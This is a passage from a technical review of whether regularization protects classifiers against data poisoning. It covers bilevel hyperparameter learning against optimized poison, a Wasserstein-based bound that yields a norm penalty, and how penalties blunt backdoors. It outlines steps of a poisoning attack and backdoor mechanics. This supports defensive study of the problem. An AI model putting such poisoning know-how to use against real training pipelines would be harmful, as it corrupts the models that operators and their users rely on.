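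Xiao and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ from the whole range of possible penalties. They don't say whether they chose it again after adding poison. They never compared weak and strong penalties of the same kind, so their experiment shows that three tuned learners are vulnerable but not whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

### Tuning as part of the attack

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, read the PDF study as using a constant $\lambda$ and argued that this gave an overly pessimistic picture. They repeated the argument for logistic regression in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), then extended it to L1 penalties and ten times as much training data in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

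Their formulation adds a third decision to the two nested problems from the start of this report:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_c}\;L(D_{val},w^\ast)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\ast\in\arg\min_w\mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_c,\lambda,w).$$

The attacker moves the poison points $D_c$ to raise the loss on $D_{val}$, the operator chooses $\lambda$ to lower the same loss, and training refits the weights for each choice of $D_c$ and $\lambda$. $D_{val}$ is a small set of trusted, clean examples that the operator keeps for tuning, and the attacker is assumed to know it. In the general version, the attacker can have a different goal, such as causing errors on a few chosen inputs, so the outer problem then has two objectives.

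The penalty is $\tfrac{e^\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ for L2 and $e^\lambda$ times the sum of absolute weights for L1, so the coefficient is positive for every value of $\lambda$.

1. Copy 350 training points, flip their labels and put them in place of 350 clean points.
2. Start from fresh weights and train for a fixed number of steps on the poisoned set.
3. Work backwards through training, as in the back-gradient attack, to find how the trusted loss changes with every feature of the poison points and with $\lambda$.
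4. Move the poison points a step in the direction that raises the loss and move $\lambda$ a step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 between 120 and 180 times, then freeze these points and begin the next batch with a new $\lambda$.

The gradient for $\lambda$ explains why poison might push the penalty up. For an L2 penalty and fully trained weights it is

$$\frac{dL_{val}}{d\lambda}=-\,e^{\lambda}\,w^\top(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L_{val}.$$

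The vector $e^\lambda(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}w$ is the rate at which the weights shrink as $\lambda$ increases. If this shrinkage lowers the trusted loss, $\lambda$ goes up. On clean data with a well-chosen penalty, no small change in $\lambda$ lowers the trusted loss. When poison inflates the weights in harmful directions, further shrinkage does lower it, so $\lambda$ rises.

In the formula, the operator chooses first and the attacker responds. If the operator instead tunes after the poisoned data arrive, the operator is responding to the attacker, and with exact optimization the loss can be no higher than in the first case. But the algorithm updates both choices together and reaches an approximate equilibrium, so its results don't strictly bound the loss in either case.

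### Learned penalties and test errors

The 2023 experiments used three two-class problems, each with 5,000 training images: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The trusted set had 500 images for the digit and clothing problems and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%. For logistic regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty and found the same pattern for L1 and L2.

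| Penalty | Error without poison | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises steeply |
| Chosen by cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises steeply |
| Fixed at a very large value | Higher, most of all on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, ending close to the large fixed penalty |

In the second row, which matters most for the dispute, an operator who tunes the penalty on clean data and then leaves it fixed is nearly as exposed as one who uses no penalty. This agrees with the PDF study, and the disagreement concerns only operators who retune using trusted data.

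The learned coefficient grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off, for both penalties and on all three datasets. It also rose with the poisoning fraction in the smaller 2020 experiments, which used 512 training and 171 trusted images and at most 16.6% poison. In a toy example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained logistic regression on 32 points in two dimensions, placed one poison point at each position of a grid in turn, and recorded which $\lambda$ gave the lowest error on the trusted data. The best $\lambda$ was largest where the point could do the most damage to an unregularized model.

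L1 and L2 penalties reduced the error by similar amounts, which is somewhat surprising because the L1 penalty adds no curvature. A learned L1 coefficient can still limit the damage by forcing more weights to zero. With a large coefficient, however, the L2 penalty kept the most important features more stable under attack than L1 did, as ridge had on the PDF files. The penalty learned on the trusted set gave a lower error but somewhat less stability.

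The experiments also covered neural networks with two hidden layers. In 2020, a network for telling dogs from fish, with about 266,000 parameters and a regularization coefficient of only $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$, reached an error of 12% at 16.6% poisoning. A fixed coefficient of 40 kept the error nearly flat as poisoning increased but raised it on clean data. Learning a coefficient for each layer gave the lowest error of the three without an attack, and under attack the error rose moderately and stopped rising at 10% poisoning.

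In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2023 experiments, regularization reduced the damage to networks more than to logistic regression. They attribute this to the networks' greater capacity, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. The learned regularization coefficients rose fastest in the second and last layers, perhaps because the attack changes those layers most. Yet a single coefficient for the whole network worked about as well as one per layer. Under heavy poisoning, the learned penalty did slightly worse than a large fixed one, probably because the search for $\lambda$ stopped at a suboptimal value.

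To compare these penalties with those in the transfer experiments, we need to put them on the same scale. On the digits, the large fixed coefficient was 1,000 and the step size was 0.1. If the coefficient applied to the average loss, each training step would multiply the weights by about $-99$, and training would diverge. The coefficient therefore probably applies to the summed loss, with the whole objective divided by the 5,000 training images. It would then be 0.2 relative to the average loss, the same as for Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularized logistic regression with 500 clean digits.

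That victim's error nonetheless rose from 5% to 28% at 20% poisoning, a much steeper rise than "moderate" suggests. The digits 0 and 8 are easier to tell apart than 8 and 9, and ten times as many training images make a well-trained model less dependent on any one direction. The attacks also optimize the points differently. Whatever the cause, the same relative penalty seems to offer different protection in the two settings, so it can't predict protection on its own.

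### What the trusted data contribute

In the one-feature ridge example from earlier sections, the clean data are ten points of each class at $x=\pm1$, and the attacker adds $k$ points at $x=5$ labelled $-1$. Suppose the operator picks $\alpha$ by the squared loss on trusted clean points. With two poison points, the weight is positive but too small, and any penalty shrinks it further, so the operator chooses $\alpha=0$. With five poison points, the weight is negative and the trusted loss falls as $\alpha$ grows, so the operator chooses the largest $\alpha$ on offer. This lowers the trusted loss only from 1.07 to about 1, and the model gets every clean point wrong at any $\alpha$.

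An operator without trusted data might run five-fold cross-validation on the same 25 points. Suppose each fold contains four clean points, two from each class, and one poison point. Training on the other four folds gives a weight of $-4/(116+\alpha)$, and the loss on the held-out fold is lowest at a weight of $-1/29$, which is the weight at $\alpha=0$. The operator therefore chooses no penalty, because each held-out fold also contains poison and fitting the poison in training lowers the held-out loss. With the trusted set, the operator could at least see that something had gone badly wrong.

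Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the same objection to cross-validation, that poison ends up in every split, but they did not test cross-validation on poisoned data. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from retuning and how much from having clean data. That comparison would be worth making, because an operator with 500 trusted images could train on those alone if the poisoned model did worse than the resulting model. Demontis and colleagues' linear models reached 4% to 5% error on the harder pair, 8 and 9, after training on 500 clean images. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialized methods could make better use of the trusted data, but they wanted to show what ordinary regularization can achieve.

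More trusted data did not always help the victim. The attacker also sees the trusted set, and a larger one lets the attacker craft poison that works on new images as well as on the set itself. With no penalty, a larger trusted set made the attack stronger on the digits and CIFAR-10. With a learned penalty, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on the digit and clothing images but a higher one on CIFAR-10. An attacker who cannot see the trusted set would presumably lose this advantage.

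All these attacks were white-box, so they may understate the damage to strongly regularized victims, some of which are harmed more by poison transferred from a surrogate than by poison crafted against them directly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test their retuned victims against transferred poison.

Retuning also complicates the advice to match the victim's penalty, because the attacker would have to predict the penalty chosen after the attack rather than copy the earlier one. If the operator retunes on trusted data and raises the penalty, a strongly regularized surrogate becomes the better match. Such surrogates also did the most damage to linear victims with fixed penalties. If the operator retunes on poisoned data, as in the cross-validation example, the penalty may stay weak. I know of no measurement of transfer to a retuned victim in either case.

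### A guarantee that turns into a penalty

A more theoretical argument for regularization starts from the operator's uncertainty about the clean data. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, looks for a model that does well on every data distribution close to the observed one, in the hope that the clean distribution is among them. He measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

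1. Each training example is an independent draw, from a poison distribution $Q$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise from the clean distribution $P$.
2. Turning the clean distribution into this mixture requires moving only a share $\beta$ of the probability, so the distance between them is at most $\beta$ times the distance between $P$ and $Q$.
3. A finite sample lies within some further distance $\zeta$ of the mixture, with high probability. The clean distribution is then within $\rho=\zeta+\beta\,W(Q,P)$ of the training set, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance.
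4. If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most $L(w)$, the clean loss is at most the training loss plus $\rho L(w)$.

Minimizing this upper bound is ordinary regularized training with the penalty $\rho L(w)$. For logistic regression, $L(w)$ is a constant times the norm of the weights, without the usual square. The norm depends on how distance between examples is measured. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm, and the largest change in any single feature gives the L1 norm.

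The coefficient $\rho$ grows in proportion to the poisoning fraction if $Q$ stays the same, and also grows with the poison's distance from the clean data. The learned penalties above also rose with the fraction but then levelled off, which this formula does not predict.

Several assumptions are doubtful for a real attack. An attacker who optimizes poison points against one another and against the training set does not draw them independently from a fixed distribution. The operator also has to know the share of poison and its distance from the clean data to set $\rho$. The theorem uses $\beta$ for both the share of poison and the permitted probability of failure, so at 20% poisoning it guarantees the bound with only 80% probability. Farokhi's supporting lemma treats the two separately, so this is easy to fix.

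The sampling term $\zeta$ is a more serious problem in high dimensions. For large samples it shrinks as $n^{-1/p}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ is the number of features plus one for the label. With 14 features, halving $\zeta$ takes about 33,000 times as much data. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, it takes $2^{785}$ times as much.

The bound may also be too weak to limit errors. Setting all the weights to zero gives a logistic loss of 0.69 and no penalty, so the minimized bound never exceeds 0.69. But a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so a model could misclassify nearly every example and still satisfy a bound near that value. The bound usefully limits errors only if the minimized regularized objective is well below 0.69.

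Farokhi tested the penalty on wine ratings, house prices and census records. The attacks replaced features with random noise, set wine ratings to 10, or flipped the census labels. Regularized models did better under heavy poisoning but worse on the wine data without poisoning. These attacks use no optimization or surrogate, so the results show that a norm penalty helps against crude corruption, but not whether it helps against optimized poison.

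### Backdoors and the price in clean accuracy

Penalties also limit backdoor attacks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* gives a formula for kernel ridge regression when the attacker adds $m$ near-identical poison points and other interactions are negligible. If the marked input closely resembles the poison and the kernel gives a point a similarity of 1 with itself, the model's score on that input shifts towards the attacker's label by

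$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $n\lambda=10$, ten poison points move the score halfway. With $n\lambda=100$, ten points move it only 9% of the way, and the attacker needs a hundred to get halfway. The penalty multiplies the number of points the attacker needs but sets no ceiling on what enough of them can do. Some victims of availability poisoning lose the protection of their penalty in much the same way as the poisoning fraction grows.

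For a linear model, the paper's penalty on input gradients is equivalent to a larger ridge penalty. The paper proves that in kernel regression the gradient penalty always reduces the effective degrees of freedom, and that its protection always comes with a worse fit to the training data. In the network experiments, ordinary data augmentation (random crops and flips) helped against the backdoor only in combination with the penalty. Training for five times as long recovered some training accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective.

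Tuning $\lambda$ on trusted data probably would not help against a backdoor. The learned $\lambda$ rises because the poison increases the loss on clean examples, but a successful backdoor barely affects clean examples, as with Khan and Abusaqer's marked digits. The trusted loss would then give the operator no reason to strengthen the penalty. The operator would need trusted examples that carry the mark, and would therefore have to know the mark already.

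For availability attacks, an operator can directly compare the clean accuracy lost to a fixed strong penalty with the accuracy it preserves under attack. On the face images of Demontis and colleagues, strong regularization lowers the linear SVM's clean accuracy by 3 points but preserves 21 points under the worst of the nine attacks at 5% poisoning, so the loss and gain balance when the probability of an attack is one in eight. On the digits, strong regularization does not reduce clean accuracy, so even a small risk of attack justifies it.

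A penalty learned on trusted data avoids most of this drawback, because it stays small until the training data are poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore advise organizations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly. A stronger penalty may also make it harder to filter out suspicious training points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang in which a stronger L2 penalty on a linear SVM sometimes made outlier detectors less effective, so an operator who raises the penalty should check that the filter still works.
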